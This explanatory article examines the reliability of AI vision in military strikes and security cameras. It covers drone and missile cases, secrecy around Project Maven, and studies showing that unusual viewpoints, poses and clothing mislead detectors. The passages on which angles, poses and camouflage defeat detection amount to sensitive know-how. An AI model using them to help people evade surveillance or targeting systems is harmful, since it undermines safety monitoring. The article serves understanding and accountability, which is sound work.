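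### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported the following month that an experimental AI system had guided the drone, citing Ukrainian military commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). They said that human operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that, once close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks.

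Good physical evidence indicates that Russia has been testing drones of this type. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, but no antennas through which a pilot could have steered. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, adds that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian officials said the computer's memory was not encrypted. They found terrain images, which would help the drone stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. In May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist had already described a group of six Russian drones that had the same type of computer and reportedly chose their own targets.

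The evidence about this drone is weaker. Officials showed the Times reporters the remains of two other drones, and Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was one of its Jetson Orin modules, but this doesn't establish what software it was running. The missing antenna makes it unlikely that a pilot was controlling the drone by radio, but a drone flying to programmed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The claim that the drone chose its own target therefore rests mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described in public.

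The accounts describe a navigation failure, and none indicates that the drone misrecognised anything. Kramer writes that it crashed into a wall while navigating towards the petrol station. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a nearby building and never reached its intended target. Even if the drone had correctly recognised and hit a propane tank, civilians might still have died, because its operators had sent it to a petrol station.

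The account became more certain as it was retold. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that this "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists it among the first "confirmed" cases of AI-driven lethal force without real-time human oversight. The entry also describes the drone as selecting and striking the petrol station, although the Ukrainian officials had said that people selected the station and the drone hit a wall.

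### Barisha, Kabul and Minab

In some fatal strikes, the software may have detected an object correctly and people then misjudged what it meant. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle that the Americans watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men in the van, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right arm.

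Days later, the general in charge of the operation said that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards American forces, according to NPR. Barakat said that his friends were driving him home from work at an olive press and that they didn't know about the raid. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. If Barakat is right, the van was falsely identified as a threat, but this would not have counted as an error in any test of the detector, because Maven had correctly detected a vehicle.

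People made the identification that led to the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, although the strike is sometimes cited as a failure of machine vision. An American drone destroyed a white Toyota Corolla near the airport and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Americans believed the car was carrying a bomb. Krebs (2023), in *Above the law*, cites a military investigation that blamed a misinterpretation of the intelligence, which included eight hours of drone video. Crootof attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous information as support for existing beliefs. Kraus reports that the military carried out the strike without using Maven.

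One member of the Maven team has argued that the ten people would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. That claim depends on the software picking out the children in time and someone calling off the strike. The software wouldn't have corrected the central mistake, because the analysts correctly saw a white car but misjudged its purpose.

Krebs describes a similar error from July 2014, when Israeli drone operators in Gaza identified several children as Hamas operatives. The attack killed four of them. The Israeli military attributed the error to misinterpretation of the drone video. People viewing small figures from above on a screen can evidently make the same kind of mistake that critics fear from software. In Afghanistan, misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm, according to research that Crootof cites.

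The deadliest and most disputed of these cases is the Tomahawk cruise missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

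People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had prepared the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which didn't show the school. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought it was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates. If these accounts are correct, the cause was outdated data. A vision model shown the site might well have correctly labelled it a building.

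Whether AI played a part is disputed. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which American officials blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence. Palantir, which built Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

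"Over-reliance on AI" could mean several things. Air Force Times reports that the platform also used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance, so staff could have trusted a ranking based on old records. That would be a serious failure of an AI-assisted process, but it would not involve a camera image. None of the published accounts describes a vision model mistaking the school or its pupils for something military.

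### The network that learned the weather

Another case often cited as a failure of military machine vision may never have happened. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly on test photographs but fails in the field. The photographer had taken all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all the pictures without them on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The details vary, and no version has a confirmed source in a named project, a report or a set of photographs.

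The mechanism in the story is real. Models can learn what researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label true. If every tank photograph were dark and every other photograph bright, a model that measured only brightness would score 100%, even on new pictures from the same two days. The story illustrates shortcuts well, but it can't count as a documented failure. Maven's drop in the Philippines is a better-documented example of scenery affecting detection, although the published figures don't show whether its models had learned a shortcut or people were simply harder to detect against jungle.

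### Why no error rate exists

Journalists have not had the kind of access to Maven that an inspector general in Maryland had to the school district's alerts. Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. He also wonders whether Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people, sometimes received a curated view. The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven supported is also classified, according to Shabibi.

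After strikes in Iraq in February 2024, US Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, says this was the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission doesn't establish whether a model mislabelled something, an analyst misjudged a correct label, or al-Rawi was close to a real target.

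Without a list of strikes that used AI, researchers can only compare the periods before and after its introduction. Shabibi did this for Somalia in an Intercept article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Project Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

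Deaths more than tripled, but mostly because the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Even that increase can't be attributed to Maven, because President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before the software arrived. Strikes there had previously required near certainty, so the rule change could have raised the death toll without any change in detection. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm from a large enough sample of cases. The figures do count against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, since deaths per strike did not fall.

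Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes. Records of that use would let investigators start counting errors. To estimate an error rate, they would also need the number of detections, including those that analysts rejected, and reliable findings about what each one actually showed. They would also need the images to learn whether clothing or viewing angle mattered.

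Secrecy can make these systems seem either more or less reliable than they are. It hides wrong labels that led to a strike, especially if the military recorded the dead as combatants, but it also hides cases where software helped analysts notice civilians in time. The public examples are ones that somebody wanted to tell, such as Simpson's warning about training data or the Maven team's story about the shepherd.

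Manson told Bateman that Central Command had struck about 7,800 targets in Iran by late March 2026. If a vision model's mistakes had caused 1% of those strikes, that would be 78 strikes, and 5% would be 390. Public information isn't enough to rule out either figure, or zero, because the military hasn't disclosed how many of the targets a vision model helped to find.

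## Why does an unusual viewing angle mislead the model?

A vision model receives only a grid of numbers for brightness or colour. Viewing a missile from almost directly overhead instead of obliquely, as in the 2021 Air Force test, can change nearly all of those numbers, even though the missile itself is the same.

### One object, many images

Suppose a security camera films a pistol 20 cm long, 14 cm tall and 3 cm thick, at one pixel per centimetre. From the side, the pistol makes an L-shape 20 pixels wide. If the person holding it then turns towards the camera by an angle θ, its width in the image, treating the pistol as a simple box, becomes

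width = 20 × cos θ + 3 × sin θ

At 60 degrees, the pistol is about 12.6 pixels wide. At 90 degrees, when the barrel points straight at the lens, it is only 3 pixels wide, and the area of the rectangle around it has shrunk from 280 pixels in side view to 42. The L-shape now looks like an upright bar, the long edge of the barrel is hidden, and the muzzle is visible.

A network's early layers respond to small patterns such as edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger ones. The two views of the pistol share few edges, so they can produce very different raw scores for "gun". Many networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image, which helps them recognise an object that has moved sideways. They have no comparable mechanism for an object that has turned, because turning brings new surfaces into view.

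Training doesn't automatically teach a model to give the same answer for two views of one object, because the loss doesn't require it. A model trained on labelled pistols seen from the side and from the front can learn both views, but if the training set contains only side views, the score for a front view depends on which learned patterns happen to appear in the image.

Developers often rotate their training images, but rotating a photograph of the front of a bus doesn't show the model the roof. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which networks trained on rotated images coped well with flat rotations but still struggled when the object turned in depth.

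An unusual angle can cause false positives as well as misses, because different objects can have nearly the same outline. A phone 15 cm tall, 7 cm wide and 1 cm thick, turned 73 degrees away from the camera, fills a box 3 pixels wide and 15 pixels tall. A pistol pointing at the lens fills a box 3 pixels wide and 14 pixels tall.

### Why training photographs favour a few views

Large image collections come mostly from photo-sharing sites such as Flickr. *ObjectNet*, a 2019 study of household objects by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, points out that people post pictures they want others to see, so these collections leave out many rotations, backgrounds and kinds of lighting. Chairs usually stand upright in such pictures, and few people photograph one from underneath. Ceiling and drone cameras record views that hardly anyone would choose for a photograph.

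Automatic cleaning can further narrow the range of training images. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) examines how a construction-robotics company builds its image library. Software finds people in site footage, estimates the positions of their joints and discards examples when the estimates are too uncertain. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent people made up only 84 of the 3,762 remaining examples, or 2.2%.

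Some of that scarcity probably comes from the filter. The researchers identified low poses in four different ways and, depending on the method, these poses passed the filter at 26% to 66% of the usual rate. If the true figure were 50%, low poses would have made up about 4.3% of the examples before filtering. Nobody checked the rejected examples by hand, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a filter like this removes people because they are hard for one model, so the next model has fewer chances to learn from them.

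### How an average hides a bad view

A detector's overall accuracy depends on how often it meets each view. If p is the share of images that show a particular view and a is the accuracy on that view, then

overall accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

Suppose a detector is right on 95% of oblique views and 25% of near-vertical ones. On a test set in which 98% of the images are oblique, its accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 25%, or about 94%. If a drone operator then uses the same detector on footage that is 80% near-vertical, its accuracy falls to 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 25%, or 39%.

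Developers may have little incentive to fix the problem. By the same calculation, raising near-vertical accuracy from 25% to 75% would add only one point to overall accuracy on the test set, but 40 points on the drone operator's footage. The gain can be even larger for a fixed camera, since one above a doorway may record every visitor from the same steep angle.

In *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025), the system correctly detected construction sites at 186 of 210 measurement points, or 89%. Accuracy was above 90% within 30 degrees of the frontal view but fell to 77.1% at 75 degrees, so someone who always approached from the side would get noticeably worse results than the overall figure suggests. The decline is much gentler than in the invented example, and most of the failures at one type of site came when the camera was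 also far away.

### Turning familiar objects

Early experiments on viewpoint mostly tested image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole picture. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects, such as school buses and traffic lights, against a plain background. Google's Inception-v3 classifier was right on 83% of ordinary upright views. When the researchers randomized the objects' rotation and position, it labeled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. Its wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 available labels.

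The 3% figure overstates the effect of angle, because random positions also put objects far away or partly outside their usual place in the frame. To separate the effects, the researchers started from poses that the classifier had got right and changed one thing at a time. Tipping the object forwards or backwards to a new random angle (its pitch) caused an error 83% of the time. The smallest change in pitch that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees. Moving the object two pixels sideways could also cause an error, so networks can be sensitive to position too.

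Many of these errors carried over to other models. The researchers took poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence and showed them to YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different photo collection. It got 75.5% of them wrong. Both collections may have too few unusual views, which would explain the result, but such poses could also be hard for networks in general.

A random viewing angle misleads a model less often than the worst possible one. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) measured both effects on 100 digital objects, keeping to angles at which people should still recognise them. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, was wrong on about 19% of natural views, 54% of random views, and 98% of the views found by searching for the most misleading angle for each object. The 54% figure is the better guide to accidental errors, unless a camera happens to be fixed at one of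 the misleading angles.

The researchers then filmed eight real objects from around the misleading viewpoints. ResNet-50 mislabelled seven of them in 81% to 100% of the frames, calling a school bus a harmonica and a pineapple a plate. It never mislabelled the eighth, an orange. Alcorn and colleagues had also found much higher accuracy for ball-like objects. This supports the explanation that changes in an object's outline mislead the model, because a ball looks much the same from every side.

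In a final test, Dong and colleagues gave 40 classifiers 10,000 images from misleading viewpoints. Most had scored between 70% and 80% on natural views, but none reached 50% on these. The researchers had picked the viewpoints for their effect on ResNet-50, so the test shows that different networks share weaknesses but doesn't measure how often they would fail in ordinary use.

Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to test classifiers on real photographs without searching for failures. They paid almost 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app specified the room, the object's orientation and whether to hold the camera above the object, beside it or at 45 degrees. The collection has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, including butcher's knives but no firearms. Six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on the same kinds of object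 in ImageNet, the standard collection they were trained on. Seven people who looked at the pictures recognised about 95% of the objects.

The researchers report accuracy gaps between the best and worst conditions of 20 points for rotation, 15 for camera viewpoint and 15 for background. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging. Each kind has about 160 photographs, or roughly 53 for each of the three viewpoints. At an accuracy near 30%, chance alone would put the best viewpoint around 10 points ahead of the worst. The overall drop in accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it can't be attributed to viewpoint alone because the photographs differed from ImageNet in several ways at once.

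### People need time too

Ollikka and colleagues compared networks with human vision more directly. They rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and turned in depth, and asked people and networks to choose between two names for each image. With no time limit, people were right on 98.9% of the turned objects, about as often as on the upright ones. The average accuracy of five leading vision networks fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on turned ones.

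Guessing alone would score 50% on this test. If a network names every object it recognises and guesses the rest, a score of 67.1% means it recognised about a third of the objects. The choice of images put the networks at some disadvantage, because the researchers had selected nearly half of the turned images so as to include ones that another network got wrong. On the remaining images, the five networks averaged 80%, while people were still almost perfect.

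The people lost much of their advantage when they had less time. Those who saw each turned object for 40 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupted processing, scored 69.8%. At 150 milliseconds, people scored 88.4%. With no time limit, people took about two seconds on average. The brain may use the extra time to gather more evidence or pass signals back to earlier visual areas, whereas these networks process each image once, in one direction.

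People who saw the images only briefly made different mistakes from the networks, though. All five networks called a stretcher a matchstick, probably because its thin legs resembled matches, but most people recognised its overall structure after seeing it for 40 milliseconds. People had more trouble with a jellyfish shaped and coloured roughly like a lampshade. The networks recognised the jellyfish, perhaps from its fine markings.

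The networks also scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned only 10 degrees from upright. Alcorn and colleagues found failures after turns of 8 degrees, but their objects started from any pose that the classifier got right, and some of those poses may already have been close to the limit of what it could recognise.

### How much of the gap has closed?

By 2024, the best models could name a single turned object almost as well as people could. Ollikka and colleagues gave the same test to vision-language models, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was right on 97.7% of the turned objects, within about a percentage point of people. Other models of the time scored from 45.8% (Claude 3 Opus) to 84.8% (GPT-4o). All of these models are now old, and choosing between two names, as the test required, is easier than finding an unnamed object in a busy scene.

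*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (February 2026) suggests that the earlier weakness came largely from how models learned. The study compared models with more than 300 people at picking out the one object that didn't match the others. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, people averaged 78.9. DINOv2, which learned from single images, scored 28.5. VGGT, which uses DINOv2 to process its images but also learned from many views of the same scenes, scored 83.0.

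Current models do much worse when they have to relate one view of a scene to another. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether they could recognise a scene after the camera had moved around it by at least 45 degrees. GPT-5.6 Luna was always right when the view hadn't changed, but it scored 31% on the rotated scenes, where guessing would give 25%. Fourteen models with downloadable weights also scored at most 31%, even though the largest had 235 times as many parameters as the smallest.

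These scores were low partly because the wrong answers were so similar to the right one. When the wrong answers differed more, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 31% to 55% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 39% to 85%. The models therefore seem to capture the layout roughly but not precisely. *MultiView-Bench* (2026), which tested how well 15 Claude, Gemini and GPT models combine several views, found a similar weakness. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.3% on a demanding 3D task, and no model reached 34% when it had only one angled view.

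People may solve problems about rotated objects by turning the object in their minds. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) cites a gap of more than 45% between people and leading models on puzzles that require rotating shapes built from cubes. This ability matters less for a gun detector than naming the object correctly. But a system does need to relate different views to judge where someone is pointing an object or whether two cameras show the same person.

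Progress also depends on the image encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that the encoders DINOv3 and CLIP generally held up well under extreme viewpoints, while SigLIP2 and TIPS got much worse. All of them did badly on one object, probably because it was extremely thin. Rifles and rolled umbrellas are also thin, but the study tested household objects, so its results may not apply to them.

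### From the ground to the air

Moving a detector from street level to a drone changes the viewing angle, the size of people in the image and the background all at once. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that two well-known older detectors lost 30% and 50% of their performance when researchers moved them from ordinary photographs to aerial images. Newer detectors have the same problem if they were trained only on ordinary photographs.

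Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, used a drone with a downward-pointing camera to film a person walking along a trail. At a height of 117 metres, a small detector trained on ordinary photographs ranked the walker among its 16 highest-scoring detections in 15.6% of frames. After training on aerial images, the figure rose to 91.7%. The test covered only one walker on one trail, and counting any of the top 16 detections is a lenient test. The aerial images also trained the detector on small figures and natural terrain, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of angle alone.

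Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, ran a newer YOLO model on public video of pedestrians from raised cameras. The model detected 43% of the people in one scene, 26% in another, and 9% in a third filmed from almost directly above, although the last figure comes from only six frames. When the software shrank the frames to the usual 640 pixels, the model made almost no detections in any scene.

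A person or object covers fewer pixels as the camera rises. If a drone with its camera pointing down climbs from 10 metres to 15, a person on the ground covers 44% as many pixels, because their width and length in the image both shrink by a third. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026), a system that matched people in drone images to ground-level pictures ranked the right person first 36.0% of the time at 10 metres and 15.9% at 15. *TDBench* (2025) used a driving simulator to capture the same scenes from heights of 5 to 150 metres, and vision-language models generally became less accurate at detecting vehicles as the camera rose.

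A view from directly above can be easier for a detector than an oblique one. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) tested detectors on drone images taken at both steep and shallow angles. They consistently did better with the camera pointing straight down than at a tilt of 30 degrees, probably because objects hide each other less and perspective distorts them less. The main problem is therefore the mismatch between the angles used in training and those seen in use, and a detector trained only from above could have the same trouble with an unfamiliar oblique view. Training on aerial images can also create a mismatch, since *FlyPose* (2026) reports that it lowers a person detector's performance on ordinary frontal views.

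Vision-language models still do worse on aerial views than on ground views. In *CrossVL* (2026), a detector built on one such model, Florence-2, scored 8.63 points lower on aerial views. *A-PAIR* (2026) set a harder task, in which a system has to find the same described person in a ground picture and an aerial one. The system found the person in both pictures in only 12.54% of test cases, and it often found them in the ground picture but missed them in the aerial one.

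Some failures on aerial images have little to do with angle. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors that look for whatever a user names in words, without training them on the aerial collection. Even the best had a false-positive rate of 69%. But cutting the list of possible labels from 80 to about three improved results 15-fold, so the detectors' main difficulty was choosing between labels. *AeroGround* (2026) found almost no difference between top-down and more frontal aerial views when models had to reason across drone and ground pictures. The models averaged about 35% with both, although they generally did worse when the two cameras faced the scene from opposite sides.

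### Crouching, lying and half hidden

A change in pose can also give the model an unfamiliar view of a person, even if the camera doesn't move. Someone who crouches has a shorter and wider outline, and their knees may cover their chest. To measure this effect, Agarwal and colleagues rendered 200 construction scenes with the same human figures, first standing and then in working poses such as kneeling and bending. They kept the people's positions, the lighting and the cameras the same. A person detector's recall was about 17 points lower with the working poses.

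Crouching people also fill fewer pixels, so the researchers repeated the test on 130 mostly unobstructed figures with the sizes matched. The gap was 29 points at the original sizes, 18 after they shrank the standing figures, and 25 after they enlarged the posed ones. Size therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest comes from the changed outline or from body parts that the pose hides.

The detector had learned about construction workers from only 200 training images, so a better-trained one might do better. Its results also depended on which figures were used. Replacing the original standing figures with a different set raised recall by about 17 points, as much as the change of pose lowered it.

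Hiding a person's legs seems to affect detection more than hiding their head. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors on street images and found that detection rates differed by an average of 21.1 points when joints in the lower body were hidden, compared with 4.7 points for the head. Because these were ordinary street scenes rather than controlled ones, people with hidden legs, such as those standing behind parked cars, may also have been harder to see for other reasons. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together more often than people with their legs apart or knees bent.

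People lying down can be even harder to detect. *Gun Source and Muzzle Head Detection* (2020), an early study of video from shootings, found that its person detector had trouble with gunmen lying flat, and attributed this to training images in which most people stand or sit. From the side, a person lying down looks roughly like a standing person turned by 90 degrees, so rotated training images might help. From the head or feet, the nearest part of the body hides most of the rest, and rotating an image can't reproduce that view.

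Carrying something changes a person's outline too, and the hands cover part of the object. None of these experiments varied what people were carrying, so they can't show how much the boy's pose in Oviedo contributed to the detector mistaking his clarinet for a rifle.

The effect of a pose also depends on the camera angle. From directly above, a standing person appears as a patch of head and shoulders about 50 cm by 30 cm, while someone lying down can cover nearly six times that area. A pose that hides a person from a street camera might therefore help a drone find them. But in a second set of flights, Venkat and Anjali filmed a person holding still on the ground in four poses, and when the person wore earth tones, the detectors ranked them among their top 16 candidates in at most 7.5% of frames. The flights didn't separate the effect of the poses from that of the clothes or the background.

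## When does clothing mislead the model?

Clothing usually covers most of a person in a camera image, so many of the pixels a detector uses to compute its scores are clothing. Clothing can mislead a model that relies more on surface pattern than on shape, or one trained on images where certain clothes appeared mostly alongside weapons. Clothes can also blend into the background and hide the person wearing them, and a model may mistake an empty jacket for a person.

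### Surface pattern against shape

People recognise a cat largely by its outline and would still call it a cat if its fur looked like elephant skin. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether neural networks do the same. They made images that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, and checked which of the two each answer matched. The result is a number called shape bias:

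shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 favour texture over shape on 70% to 80% of trials (a shape bias of 20% to 30%). People generally favour shape.

The formula excludes answers that match neither cue. If a model classifies 1,000 of these images and its answers match the texture on 450, the shape on 150 and neither on 400, its shape bias is 25%, even though only 15% of its answers match the shape.

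Networks probably learn to rely on texture because doing so rarely causes errors on ordinary photographs. Cat fur nearly always appears with a cat's outline, so a model that has learned only the fur still gets the label right, and it can recognise fur from a small patch. A camouflage jacket has the blotches of foliage but the outline of a person, so a model that depends on texture could give its wearer a low "person" score. Similarly, the glossy black finish of an umbrella handle could raise its "gun" score.

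The original experiment probably overstates this effect for clothing, because the misleading texture in its images also filled the background, whereas a jacket covers only its wearer. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* found that removing the texture around the object raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training them on images with altered textures did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that some of the borrowed textures carried outlines of the object they came from, so a network that gave the "texture" answer may have been responding to a shape.

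Some newer models rely less on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) repeated the test on a collection of small images and found that standard image encoders still relied mostly on texture, while encoders trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) found that models also relied more on shape when their training imitated how human vision develops. This may work because newborns see a blurred world, and blur removes fine texture but leaves large outlines.

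The old finding that networks rely more on texture than on shape may therefore not hold for a detector bought today. These experiments also tested whole objects with swapped surfaces, not people in misleading clothes.

### When the clothes come with the gun

A model can also learn to treat certain clothes as evidence of a gun. This is sometimes reasonable, since someone in a police uniform is more likely to be carrying a holstered pistol. It causes errors when the link between the clothes and guns is much stronger in the training images than where the camera is installed.

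Bayes' rule shows how large the error can get. In terms of odds, it is

odds of a gun = odds given the clothes × how strongly the object favours "gun"

Suppose half of the training images of people in camouflage contain a gun, so the odds of a gun given the clothes are 1 to 1. A camouflaged person is holding something dark and blurred, and such objects are three times as common in images with a gun as in images without one. The odds rise to 3 to 1, and a model that has learned the training mix well gives a 75% probability of a gun.

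The 75% estimate would be correct for new images with the same mix. But at a school where one camouflaged person in 10,000 is armed, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the same object raises them to 3 to 9,999, or about 0.03%. The model's 75% estimate is therefore about 2,500 times too high.

Counting people gives the same result. Among a million camouflaged people at such schools, 100 are armed and 999,900 are not. If 6% of the armed people and 2% of the others hold something that looks like this object, then 6 of those objects are guns and 19,998 are harmless, so guns make up 0.03% of them.

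These numbers are illustrative, because no vendor has published its training mix. The table adds two more invented cases, one with plain clothes and one at a battlefront. The object is equally ambiguous in every case.

| Person holding the object | Share with a gun in training | Model's answer | Share armed in use | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In camouflage, at a school | 50% | 75% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
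| In plain clothes, at a school | 5% | 14% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| In camouflage, at the front | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the system raises an alert for the person in camouflage but not for the one in plain clothes, even though both hold the same object. If the model scores each label separately, the camouflage added about 2.9 to the raw score for "gun".

This shortcut can also cause false negatives. To reach 0.7, an object's appearance has to favour "gun" by only 2.3 to 1 if the person holding it wears camouflage, but by 44 to 1 if they wear plain clothes. A partly hidden pistol might not look enough like a gun to meet the higher ratio, so the model could fail to report a gunman in jeans.

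Clothing matters much less when the object is clear. If the object's appearance favours "gun" by 10,000 to 1, the model gives a probability of a gun above 99% whatever the person is wearing. Relying on clothing is therefore most dangerous when objects are small, blurred or half-covered, which is common in security camera footage.

*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a small experimental detector, trained on 400 images, that labelled a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer as firearms. Its average precision, a score that combines precision and recall across thresholds, was 0.41 overall but only 0.15 for small objects. The researchers also ran it on images from the Internet Movie Firearms Database, which catalogues guns in films. A detector trained on film images would probably learn to associate certain clothing with guns, because costume designers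 dress soldiers and gangsters to be recognisable.

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner would use the training images, and a real network only approximates this. Training tends to bring the network closer to that ideal, because the usual loss is lowest when a model's percentages match the frequencies in its training images. It is unknown whether the costume had this effect on the detector in the clarinet case.

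The same arithmetic applies to traits such as ethnicity and sex. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, warns that unrepresentative data could lead military systems to single out members of particular ethnic groups, or to treat all civilian men as combatants. If most adult men in the training data were labelled "combatant", being a man would raise the score just as camouflage does in the example. She gives no measurements. By contrast, a uniform worn by both armies, as in Ukraine, doesn't change the odds of "enemy".

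### Do dress and skin colour change a judgement of threat?

A user can ask a vision-language model whether a person in a picture looks dangerous. These models are trained on large collections of pictures and text, which include people's stereotypes. There is good evidence that clothing changes the models' descriptions of a person, but much less evidence that it changes their assessments of danger.

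The most careful test of clothing is *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated 500 artificial faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one thing at a time, such as the hair, glasses or clothes. Six models with downloadable weights chose between opposite descriptions of the person, such as "wealthy" or "poor" and "honest" or "fraudulent". The researchers used 25 such pairs and asked each question 12 times per image, varying the order of the options because order alone can change a model's answer.

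Clothing had a larger effect than anything else the researchers changed. Worn or damaged clothes typically lowered the share of favourable answers by about 17 percentage points, while business clothes raised it by about 12. The effect of an outfit can also depend on the wearer's age. Streetwear lowered the share by almost 7 points for young faces but raised it by nearly 2 for elderly ones.

Some of the clothing effect may come from the framing, because the clothing pictures showed the whole body and the original portraits showed only the head and shoulders. Framing can't explain the difference of nearly 30 points between worn and business clothes, since both sets of pictures showed the whole body.

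Averaged over all the visual changes, the effect was large for "stylish" and "wealthy" but close to zero for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy", the judgements most closely related to danger. This is mildly reassuring, but the average includes many changes, such as hair colour, so it could hide a strong effect of one garment. Kolli and colleagues also didn't ask whether anyone was armed or dangerous.

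In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked about danger, but they tested faces rather than clothes. They showed eight vision-language models 1,505 real photographs cropped to the face. Nine of the multiple-choice questions concerned policing and the law, including whether the person was likely to pose a security threat, looked suspicious in public, or seemed capable of violence. One asked whether the image contained any object that someone could mistake for a weapon.

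The differences between groups were small. On the legal questions, the share of unfavourable answers differed by an average of 2.1 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest shares. The gap was 1.8 points between men and women and 1.2 between age groups. The researchers reported no significance tests. Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of five racial groups, and one of those groups had only 83 photographs.

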